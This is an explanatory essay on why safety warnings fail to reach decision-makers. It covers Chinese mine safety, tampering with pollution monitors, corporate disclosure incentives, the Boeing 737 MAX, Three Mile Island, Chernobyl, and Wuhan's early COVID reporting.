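Jia and Nie blame collusion between provincial officials and mine managers. A province that shares in a mine's revenue gains from dangerous but profitable methods, and so does an official who takes bribes. Such deals are illegal and depend on trust, which should be easier for an official with local ties. In each province one vice governor was responsible for mine safety, and about 43 percent of these officials had been born in the province. During provincial control, death rates were about twice as high under locally born vice governors as under those from elsewhere. There was no clear difference before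 1998 or after 2001. The published version of the study describes the same pattern as a correlation. Other things also changed in these years, but any explanation based on those changes would have to account for why the increase depended on where an official was born.

The reform put the same provincial government in charge of a mine's revenue and its safety inspections, so the inspectors answered to people who profited from the coal. It did not decentralize the system in the sense of creating many organizations that could each give a warning, and a miner in Shanxi had no more ways to report a danger in 1999 than in 1997. A national agency has been responsible for mine safety since 2001, but Yang and colleagues note that its local branches still depend on local governments for money and tend to respond to them first.

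In 2016 China began moving control of local environmental agencies from counties to cities. *Curbing elite capture or enhancing resources* argues that the change can reduce air pollution, more probably by weakening the influence of local interests than by giving the agencies more resources.

Removing local control makes an inspector more independent of the mine, but provincial leaders can still adjust the figures that determine their own promotion. Yang and colleagues recommend a form of direct reporting, in which accident reports go to every level of government at once. They also want labor unions and the media to take part so that officials are not the only source of information.

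### Taking the reporting away from officials

Another solution is to automate the reporting. Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution to the central government, which judged them by the results. During its "war on pollution", the government introduced stations that measured the air and sent in the readings automatically. Cities switched on different days, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses those dates to make 654 city-level comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after automation. Air does not usually become much dirtier overnight, so a sudden jump in reported pollution suggests that the earlier figures were false.

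Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution. An earlier version of the study, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), found more underreporting in cities that were poorer or more polluted. The missing information mattered to residents, who searched online for face masks and air filters more often once the new figures appeared.

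Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held up with different weather data and a different statistical method. They also checked satellite measurements, which should not jump when a city changes its equipment on the ground. They found a small jump in one part of the sample under one set of weather data, but none in the full sample, and judged that the small jump did not undermine the original finding.

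Automation made it harder to change the readings, so officials had reason to look for other ways to improve them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* that local governments concentrated on cleaning the air around the monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2 percent compared with areas farther away. The air near the monitors did improve, but readings taken there are less representative of the rest of the city.

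Some officials tampered with air-monitoring equipment. In Linfen, a city in Shanxi, officials and staff from the company that ran the stations blocked air inlets, sprayed water on sensors and blew air at the equipment with electric fans. This lowered the readings by 30 to 50 percent. Police detained 16 people, and a court sentenced the former head of the city's environmental bureau to two years in prison.

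The company was there because in late 2016 the central government had taken about 1,500 stations away from local governments and handed them to six private firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then began to buy more from whichever firm ran their stations. After these contracts were signed, pollution readings on the ground fell while satellite measurements did not change. The paper roughly estimates that collusion canceled 65 to 130 percent of the reform's benefit in the affected cities.

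Lin Yang (2026), who discussed *Strategic Capture of Monitors* at a conference, accepted that local governments had awarded the contracts but was less sure that these were bribes. A city might hire the firm that already ran its national stations for convenience. The satellite data cover squares about 10 kilometers across, so they could also miss a real improvement near a monitor if the pollution had moved a few kilometers away. Yang argued that even if the finding is right, officials now had to award real contracts to manipulate the readings, whereas before they could simply alter them.

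Local agencies in the United States also have a reason to avoid bad readings when higher authorities judge them by their own monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American air pollution monitors for signs that someone had switched them off to avoid recording high pollution. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

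## Do competing firms pass on warnings better than state industries?

A private firm has no death ceiling to stay under, but bad news can drive away its customers. Customers may also abandon a firm caught hiding a danger, and rivals have a reason to expose it. Whether a firm passes on a warning depends partly on which of these pressures is stronger.

### Why a firm might keep quiet

Suppose a company finds a flaw in the pumps it makes. Announcing the flaw and repairing the pumps would cost the company $10 million but save its 20 customers $2 million each in expected accident losses, or $40 million in total, so the repairs are worthwhile overall. But the company is better off keeping quiet if it expects to pay only $5 million in compensation as a result. Rivals that use the same design would also learn of the flaw from an announcement without paying for any tests.

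A written warning can also become evidence in court. Suppose the $5 million represents a one in a hundred chance of having to pay $500 million after an accident, and a memo proving that the company knew of the flaw would raise the payment to $1.5 billion. Once an engineer has written the memo, the expected cost of silence rises to $15 million, which is more than the repairs cost. This gives the company a reason to make the repairs, as liability law is meant to do. But managers who foresee this may discourage engineers from writing memos, and some firms do deliberately keep fewer records.

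### Why silence should look suspicious

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why hiding bad news might not work. Suppose five companies sell pumps. If buyers knew how safe each pump was, they would pay $100 for the safest and $80, $60, $40 and $20 for the others. Each company knows how safe its own pump is and can prove it. If all five say nothing, buyers will pay only the average, $60, for any pump, so the company with the safest pump publishes its test results and gets $100. Buyers will now pay only $50, the average for the other four, so the second company publishes too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the company with the least safe pump is silent, and buyers correctly conclude that its pump is the least safe.

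Disclosure can stop early if it is expensive. Suppose publishing costs each company $25, perhaps because the results would help people sue it. The two best companies still publish. The third would be left with $35 after costs but gets $40 if it stays silent with the two worst, so three of the five publish nothing.

Unraveling also requires buyers to know that the company has something to reveal. Suppose half of all pumps are safe and worth $100, half are flawed and worth $20, and only half of the companies have tested theirs. Companies that found their pumps safe will say so. The silent ones either found a flaw or never tested, and their pumps are worth about $47 on average, so a company that found a flaw gains about $27 per pump by hiding it. If buyers knew that 90 percent of companies had tested, the gain would fall to about $7. A law that requires every company to test its products can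 therefore discourage concealment even if it doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

Finally, buyers have to know what to ask about. An airline will notice if a manufacturer doesn't publish an aircraft's fuel consumption, but not if it fails to mention a system the airline has never heard of.

### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was an updated version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On October 29, 2018, one of these sensors gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight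 on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

People at Boeing had noticed the main dangers years earlier, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012 a test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. In 2016 another internal warning concerned faulty sensor data and the possibility of repeated MCAS activation, which happened in both crashes.

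The 2015 and 2016 warnings came from authorized representatives, Boeing employees who check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. Four representatives knew about the simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to report the test. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Like Chinese mine inspectors who depended on a provincial government, the representatives worked for the organization they were supposed to check.

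Boeing also chose to tell outsiders less about MCAS. At a 2013 meeting, employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed to move the stabilizer, the part of the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

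Competition seems to have made this worse. Boeing was under great financial pressure to keep up with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to switch their pilots to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for an extra airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to a simulator requirement. Most airlines had no reason to think there was anything to ask about, so Boeing's silence about MCAS did not look suspicious. Airbus would presumably have pointed out the problem, but it had no access to Boeing's test results.

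In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, told the head of the 737 program that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". He was worried about quality on the production line, not MCAS. Pierson testified that when he said the military would have stopped production, the manager answered that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept increasing production.

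The airline also failed to pass on a warning. The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized the problem, and the crew cut the power to the stabilizer and landed safely. The captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log but not the steps that had saved the aircraft. The next crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times without that information before the aircraft crashed.

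### Between the two crashes

In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with unexpected movements of the stabilizer, but the order didn't mention MCAS. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines a few days later. An FAA risk analysis in December estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. By the second crash, airlines knew that MCAS existed and the FAA had estimated the danger, so the main failure in those months was not acting on a warning that had arrived.

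The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union, Canada and others had already done so. These authorities did not need American permission, so they could ground the aircraft in their own airspace while the FAA hesitated.

Accident investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia established what had happened on the two flights, and American newspapers published whistleblowers' accounts. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and whistleblowers gave it more documents, including the 2016 survey. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, often in harsh language. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee itself noted that some of the representatives' failures to inform the FAA broke no rules. But the emails and meeting minutes quoted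 in the report were written before the crashes, so hindsight did not shape them.

The FAA had internal problems similar to Boeing's. In a draft survey of its safety staff from February 2020, 49 percent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent named fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting them.

### Three Mile Island

The Boeing case can't show whether a state industry would have done better. Nuclear power allows a closer comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union each had a serious reactor accident after engineers had identified the danger.

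In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Water escaped through it and the cooling system's pressure fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure. The operators apparently concluded from this that the system had plenty of water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more. The event did no serious harm. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and after about 20 minutes someone stopped the leak by closing a second valve.

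Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had made the reactor, investigated the event. So did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), an inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that people in three organizations had then recognized the danger:

- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that if the same thing had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that part of the core would have been left without water.
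- In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make the same mistake in a similar event.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, analyzed the misleading combination of falling pressure and rising water level. Babcock & Wilcox received this analysis in April 1978 and took nine months to respond.

None of these warnings reached the utilities that operated the reactors. Babcock & Wilcox also had not told its customers that relief valves at its plants had stuck open nine times before the accident.

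On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to pick out the important ones. The water level rose, and the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was left without water for long periods, and the metal casing failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that, even with the valve open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not reduced the flow. A clear instruction based on the Davis-Besse event might therefore have prevented the accident.

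Three organizations knew about the danger. The independent analyses made it more likely that someone would understand the problem, but they did little to increase the number of ways a warning could reach the control rooms. The utility's engineer sent his analysis to the manufacturer, the NRC and an NRC advisory committee, so his warning depended on offices that already had similar information and had not acted on it.

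The NRC could also label a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants and license each plant without waiting for a solution, as the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found. As a result, a flaw in many reactors could delay a license less than a flaw in one. The agency had also not made systematic use of a major 1974 government study, which found that small leaks like this one were much more likely than the large ones the NRC concentrated on.

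Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, later claimed $4 billion from the NRC for failing to tell it about Davis-Besse. The NRC rejected the claim, according to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, a blog post strongly critical of the agency.

### Chernobyl

The reactors at Chernobyl belonged to a Soviet type called the RBMK, in which the nuclear reaction could speed up when the cooling water turned to steam, because water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going and steam absorbs very few. The control rods, which operators lowered into the core to slow the reaction, had a separate flaw. Most had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core and could briefly speed up the reaction there. With nearly all the rods raised, an emergency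 shutdown could therefore increase the power before reducing it. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

The Soviet nuclear industry had evidence of both problems. On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first Leningrad reactor destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But a ministry commission found that the design itself was to blame, according to a Soviet commission whose findings appear in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. In 1976 the ministry commission recommended more work on the reactor's safety, and the Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research center, called for a faster shutdown system. The industry did not carry out the recommendations, and nobody told the managers of other RBMK plants the real causes of the accident.

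Plants did get a new rule after the Leningrad accident. It required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 fully inserted control rods in the core, and to shut the reactor down if they could not. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there and at other plants thought the rule was meant to keep power even across the core. The documentation didn't mention that an emergency shutdown could become dangerous below the limit. Dyatlov was in charge of the test that ended in the explosion, so he had a strong interest in making this argument, but the IAEA's advisers agreed that the operators did not know the limit's importance for safety. The computer that calculated the rod equivalent was about 50 meters from the control panel and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation.

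In November and December 1983, engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl measured the control-rod effect directly. The Chernobyl reactor was Unit 4, which later exploded. The commissions overseeing the tests proposed changing the rods and limiting how far operators could raise them. The scientific manager of the RBMK program called the effect extremely dangerous and wrote that more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief design engineer told all the RBMK plants about the effect and promised restrictions and design changes. But the restrictions never came, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people seem to have believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

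Unlike the news from Davis-Besse, the news from Ignalina reached the plants, but only as notice of a future change, and no instruction followed. A manager who read it could reasonably have waited for the designers to decide what to do. The Soviet commission concluded that the designers had not warned operating staff about the real danger, partly because they had never calculated how bad the consequences might be.

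On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but the power fell and they could not get it back above about 200. They went ahead anyway, with almost all the control rods raised. When they started an emergency shutdown, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods had probably contributed decisively to the accident, although they could not be certain what had started the surge.

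### How the official account changed

In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the accident on an unlikely combination of rule violations by the operators. An international advisory group, INSAG, found this plausible, and the IAEA submitted the group's report to its member states that September (*Post-Accident Review Meeting*, 1986). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, the Soviet experts admitted that steam could speed up the reaction. But they did not mention the control rods. Western analysts then had trouble reproducing the power surge from the Soviet data, so they looked for an additional cause, and some publicly suggested the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

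INSAG's revised report, INSAG-7, published in November 1992, withdrew several of the accusations against the operators. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had authorized the operators to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and they had also followed normal procedures when they blocked the turbine signal. They had kept too few rods in the core, but INSAG now considered this dangerous mainly for reasons that nobody had explained to them. It called the long failure to correct the rods' design "reprehensible" and put much more weight on the reactor's design and the regulator's lack of independence.

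INSAG still criticized the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned for. In Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov objected that some of the conditions INSAG criticized were unavoidable in normal operation. He has a point about the design, but it doesn't explain why the staff continued with the test when they could not reach its planned conditions.

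| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier events | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Leningrad, 1975; startup tests at Ignalina and Chernobyl, 1983 |
| Who recognized the danger | Engineers at the manufacturer and another utility; an NRC official | Reactor designers, scientific advisers and startup commissions |
| Remedy available | Better instructions for operators | New rods, a faster shutdown system, limits on raising the rods |
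| What reached the plant | Nothing | A limit without its main safety reason; notice of changes that never came |
| Time from the last event to the accident | 18 months | Almost two and a half years |

### What two accidents can prove

In both countries, engineers had correctly identified a danger and written it down, but the operators still did not know what they needed to know. Having private manufacturers and several independent organizations therefore does not guarantee that a warning will reach operators. Nor can Soviet secrecy be assumed to explain the whole failure at Chernobyl, since a similar failure happened without it.

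The comparison can't show which system loses more warnings. These two cases are famous because the warnings failed, while a warning that leads to a new instruction in time usually attracts little attention. Accident rates don't help much either. American reactors had operated for a little over 400 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island, and one accident in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 70 reactor-years and one in 16,000. Even a large difference between the two countries' accident rates could therefore be due to chance.

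The harm done by the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl is also a poor measure of how well each system passed on warnings, because the plants were physically so different. Three Mile Island released at most 17 curies of radioactive iodine, while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling system and another 10.6 million in water inside the containment building. Chernobyl's reactor had no such building around it, though the Soviet commission thought there was too little research to say whether one would have greatly reduced the damage.

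The American case was not a pure market either. Reactor manufacturers competed for orders, but most utilities had regional monopolies. The regulator that failed to pass on the warning was a federal agency, and the engineer who raised the alarm worked for a federally owned utility.

### What the American industry changed

The two countries differed more clearly in how quickly the truth came out. President Carter's commission reported on October 30, 1979, seven months after Three Mile Island, and described the missed warnings in public. Its 12 members, who came from many walks of life according to Physics Today, blamed the accident mainly on "people-related problems" but did not hold the operators entirely responsible. A comparable account of Chernobyl took more than six years. The difference depended on having an inquiry that was independent of the manufacturer, the utility and the NRC and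 could publish its findings, and had little to do with competition.

Within about a year of the accident, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to develop standards and inspect plants. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, written soon after INPO's founding, put its budget at $11 million a year and described plans to inspect every participating plant annually. Experienced staff from other plants take part in the inspections. INPO also collects event reports from its members and circulates the lessons, which nobody had done with Davis-Besse.

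Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to harsh but private reviews and the participation of top executives from every American nuclear station. A manager who has to explain a bad review in front of other chief executives has a reason to fix the problem, and a private review is less likely to frighten customers or help someone sue. But privacy also prevents the public from checking whether the reviews are as tough as the industry says.

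A shared financial risk may also have helped. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for nuclear accidents, all reactor owners must contribute if an accident at one reactor causes very large losses. Devanney argues that the utilities realized after Three Mile Island that they were insuring each other, and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. This shared liability gives each utility a reason to care about flaws in other companies' plants, which the pump maker in the earlier example lacked. But Reitze and Rowe (1987) considered the insurance fund far too small for a serious accident and thought the deferred payments created an illusion of coverage. If they were right, the contributions were probably too small to worry the utilities much. Utilities may have been more afraid that another accident would end nuclear power in the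 United States. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a book about INPO, Rees calls the success of this self-regulation surprising.

American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent of the time in the late 2000s. Utility officials gave INPO much of the credit, but it is hard to say how much was due to INPO, because new NRC rules or better equipment could also have helped. The figure also measures output, not safety. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Project on Government Oversight, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, found that some "high priority" safety issues that the NRC had to resolve had stayed open for nearly 20 years. INPO's model may be harder to copy in an industry whose members compete, because a company that helps a rival fix its product could lose sales to it.

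### What followed Chernobyl

The Soviet government did not publicly announce the Chernobyl accident until the evening of April 28, almost three days after the explosion and after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the radiation. By then the government had set up a commission to study the causes, and it later invited IAEA representatives to visit the plant. Within a month and a half, Soviet engineers announced changes to the reactors that included extra absorbers and a limit on how far operators could raise the rods. They later installed a shutdown system that took 2.5 seconds. The speed of these changes supports the Soviet commission's view that the designers had known how to make the reactor safer before the accident.

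The accident also led to new international arrangements. In September 1986 governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to inform others promptly if an accident could spread significant radiation across a border. In 1989 nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. WANO used INPO's approach of peer reviews and shared event reports, and included operators from both sides of the Cold War.

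The convention would have required the Soviet Union to report the explosion at Chernobyl, but not the results of the tests at Ignalina. Operators now exchange that kind of information through WANO.

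## How have China and the United States handled the first signs of an outbreak?

In 2004, the same year it gave its provinces death ceilings, China opened a national reporting network to keep local officials from hiding outbreaks. The network let hospitals report cases directly to Beijing, a channel that mine safety lacked. It detected several diseases early but failed in Wuhan in December 2019.

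### What China built after SARS

SARS, a dangerous pneumonia, began in Guangdong province in 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, the Chinese government waited more than two months before telling the World Health Organization (WHO) and its own people. The disease infected 8,096 people worldwide and killed 774. Huang writes in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* that leaders took decisive action only in mid-April 2003, after Jiang Yanyong, a retired doctor, publicized the cover-up. George Gao, who later ran the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), said in the interview *One world, one health* that people had at first hoped SARS "would just go away".

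The new network cost 730 million yuan, and local governments paid about two thirds of it. The *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* reports that by 2014 the network covered 98 percent of health facilities at county level and above, and 94 percent of those in townships. Hospitals used it to report 39 listed diseases. They could also enter a "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause), so a doctor did not need to identify a new virus before reporting a case. Staff in Beijing could see an entry within hours.

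A New York Times investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes some successes in China. In 2013, hospitals had to report cases of a new bird flu within two hours of confirming them. In March 2019, Gao said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again. That July, more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill about a feverish traveler. In November, the authorities alerted the public to pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases.

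But the hospitals that entered the cases still answered to local officials. Over the years they began asking local health authorities before reporting anything awkward, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders. Doctors also had little to gain from reporting. Wei Peng, who worked at a fever clinic in Wuhan, told the South China Morning Post (*Why did China's multimillion-dollar early warning system fail?*, 2020) that he had never heard of the network and would not have bothered with it. "There is no gain for you if you report," he said. Fever clinics cost hospitals money, and a hospital consultant told the newspaper that doctors' pay depended on profitability.

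### How the first cases stayed out of the network

On December 27, 2019, Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist in Wuhan, told her hospital that three members of one family had an unexplained pneumonia. She thought the disease was probably infectious because they had fallen ill together. The hospital promptly informed the district disease control center. On the same day, a genomics company telephoned another hospital, Wuhan Central, to say that a patient's sample contained a new coronavirus. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) found that several laboratories had results in December that suggested an outbreak of a new virus.

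The first known patient fell ill on December 1 or 8, depending on the source, so Zhang's report came 19 to 26 days later, compared with the seven days that the 7-1-7 target allows for detection. The first few cases of a new pneumonia look much like other winter pneumonias, which is enough to explain this part of the delay without a cover-up.

By December 30, local disease control offices had counted 25 cases, but they did not begin entering them in the national network until January 3. On the evening of December 30, Gao was looking through group chats when he saw two notices that Wuhan's health commission had sent to the city's hospitals. He telephoned the head of Wuhan's disease control center and learned that cases already far exceeded the reporting threshold. He then alerted the National Health Commission, the ministry above China CDC, which sent a team to Wuhan the next day. This account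 comes from political scientist Dali Yang's article *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19. Here's the story* (Good Authority, 2020).

Officials in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, gave a different account. They said they had passed the information on in time, and they gave Zhang an award. Huang also thinks the surveillance system appeared to be working at this point, since the national authorities knew of the outbreak within four days of Zhang's first report. That is fairly quick, but little of the speed was due to the network. Someone had leaked the first notice online within 12 minutes, and a deputy director of China CDC later admitted that local officials had been slow to activate direct reporting.

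### Ai Fen and Li Wenliang

On December 30, Ai Fen, the head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report that said a patient had SARS. She informed the hospital's public health and infectious disease departments, circled "SARS" in red, and sent a picture of the report to a former classmate and some colleagues. The picture reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, who told a private group of medical school classmates that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS.

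On January 2 a senior hospital official severely rebuked Ai and told her not to discuss the cases even with her husband. Police had announced the day before that they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors". On January 3 police made Li sign a letter saying he had made a false statement that had "severely disturbed social order". He went into hospital with symptoms of the new disease on January 12 and died on February 7, aged 33.

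Li's message mistakenly said that patients had SARS, because the laboratory had confused the new virus with the closely related SARS virus. But a colleague who believed the message would have put on a mask and isolated the patients, which was the right thing to do. A rule that punishes inaccurate warnings would punish most early warnings about a new disease, because nobody can describe the disease accurately yet.

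Ai had used the official channel first, without success. She obeyed the order to keep quiet and later said she regretted that she "didn't keep screaming".

### Three weeks of reassuring figures

China waited until January 20 to confirm that the virus spread between people. Most of the delay after Zhang's report therefore came after Beijing had learned of the outbreak. Yang argues that the authorities already had a lot of data by New Year's Eve, including genetic sequences from several laboratories. In his view, officials and experts misread the data because they expected a disease that people caught from animals at a market, and they gave too little weight to signs that it was spreading between people.

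From January 3, Wuhan's health commission counted a patient as a case only if the patient had visited the Huanan seafood market or had close contact with another patient who had. This rule made the mistaken theory that every case was connected to the market look correct, because it excluded the patients who could have shown that the virus was spreading elsewhere.

The provincial authorities made reporting even harder. Huang cites a Caixin report that provincial officials deleted two cases a hospital had submitted on January 9. On January 12, they banned reporting any new case until city and provincial experts had confirmed it and the provincial health commission had approved it. Direct reporting stopped from January 10 to January 24.

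Wuhan and Hubei held their annual political meetings during these weeks, and the city issued no updates on the outbreak during its meeting. On January 11 it lowered its official case count from 59 to 41, where it stayed through January 16. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 1,723 people in Wuhan had symptoms by January 12, about 42 times the official count. Honest reporting would also have missed some cases, since tests were scarce and many infections were mild, but doctors in several hospitals already knew that staff had caught the disease. One hospital held an internal meeting about keeping such infections out of the news.

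Some local officials apparently took this risk because they thought the outbreak would fade like earlier bursts of bird flu. *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* suggests another reason, which is that superiors may see an uncertain report as an attempt to shift responsibility upward. Officials can avoid that suspicion by waiting until they are sure, but an epidemic may be under way by then.

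Central authorities share the blame. On January 3 the National Health Commission ordered laboratories to hand over their virus samples or destroy them. A team led by Zhang Yongzhen of Fudan University published the first genetic sequence on January 11, and the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Swaine judges that Beijing mostly followed its crisis procedures well, except in early reporting, and notes that the first expert teams from Beijing also missed the danger. Xi Jinping later said that he had given instructions about the virus on January 7. According to Echowall, the power to warn the public belonged to the National Health Commission, so China CDC could not have done so by itself.

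People outside Hubei's chain of command helped show that the virus was spreading from person to person. On January 13, Thailand found a case in a traveler from Wuhan who had not visited the market. A hospital in Shenzhen then found the virus in a family that included someone who had never been to Wuhan, and on January 17 Yuen Kwok-yung of the University of Hong Kong sent China CDC an urgent email about it. Yuen joined a new expert team led by Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS. Doctors in Wuhan gave the team scripted answers, but Zhong persisted and learned that one patient had infected 14 health workers.

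Several research teams have estimated that acting five days sooner might have halved the number of infections, and that acting one, two or three weeks sooner might have prevented about 66, 86 or 95 percent of them. These estimates imply that cases were growing 2.6- to 3-fold each week, so each day of delay raised the number by roughly 15 percent. The estimates come from models, which assume that the government would have imposed equally strict measures when it knew of far fewer cases.

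### Zero-COVID and the warnings against it

Once leaders in Beijing accepted the warning, they acted faster and on a larger scale than almost any other government could have. On January 23 they stopped Wuhan's public transport and barred its residents from leaving. Two months later the outbreak in China was largely under control, while other countries were still struggling to test people. The resulting policy of trying to eliminate every local outbreak probably saved a great many lives in 2020 and 2021.

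The same authority was slow to adapt when conditions changed. The Omicron variant spread so easily that eliminating it required much longer and more frequent lockdowns. In early 2022 it killed thousands of people in Hong Kong, most of them elderly and many unvaccinated. This was a warning to the mainland, where many old people had not had enough doses either. In May 2022 Cai and colleagues estimated in *Nature Medicine* that an uncontrolled Omicron wave could kill about 1.55 million people in China. They also found that vaccinating older people and giving patients antiviral drugs would prevent most of these deaths.

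The government had therefore received good advice about how to end the policy safely. But that same month, the Communist Party's top leaders promised to fight anyone who doubted or denied the policy. Shortly afterward, the head of the WHO called it unsustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks. Shanghai's 25 million residents spent about two months under lockdown. In November, only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster dose. Protests broke out late that month, and on December 7 the government dropped most of the restrictions as winter began.

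China reported about 60,000 COVID-related deaths in hospitals for the five weeks to January 12, 2023. Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Network Open*, estimated about 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the two months after the zero-COVID policy ended. They extrapolated from obituaries at Chinese universities and from internet searches, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. Even the low end is more than ten times the official figure, although the official count covered a shorter period and only hospital deaths.

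Yang thinks zero-COVID also delayed reform of disease reporting. The health ministry published a draft of a new infectious diseases law in October 2020, but legislators did not begin reviewing it until October 2023. While the government was presenting its response as a triumph, it had little wish to dwell on what had gone wrong in Wuhan.

### The laws of 2025

China's revised infectious diseases law took effect on September 1, 2025. *COVID-19 and China's Newly Revised Infectious Diseases Law* (Changhao, 2025) explains that it covers outbreaks of unknown cause, which previously fell outside the law until the government had classified the disease. Hospitals must report these outbreaks within two hours. The law bans interference with reporting and sets penalties for local governments, hospitals and disease control centers. It also protects people who lawfully report a disease, even if the report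 turns out to be a false alarm.

A second law, which took effect on November 1, applies similar rules to public health emergencies in general. It lets a county government skip a level when it reports upward, according to Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025). In February 2026 the national disease control agency added rewards for the first people to report a major outbreak. Each person can receive up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) per outbreak, along with preference for professional honors (National Medical Center for Infectious Diseases, 2026).

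| Problem in Wuhan | New rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals waited for local approval | Two-hour reporting and a ban on interference | Hospitals still depend on local officials |
| Police punished a doctor over a partly mistaken warning | Safe harbor for lawful reports | A message to colleagues may not count as a report |
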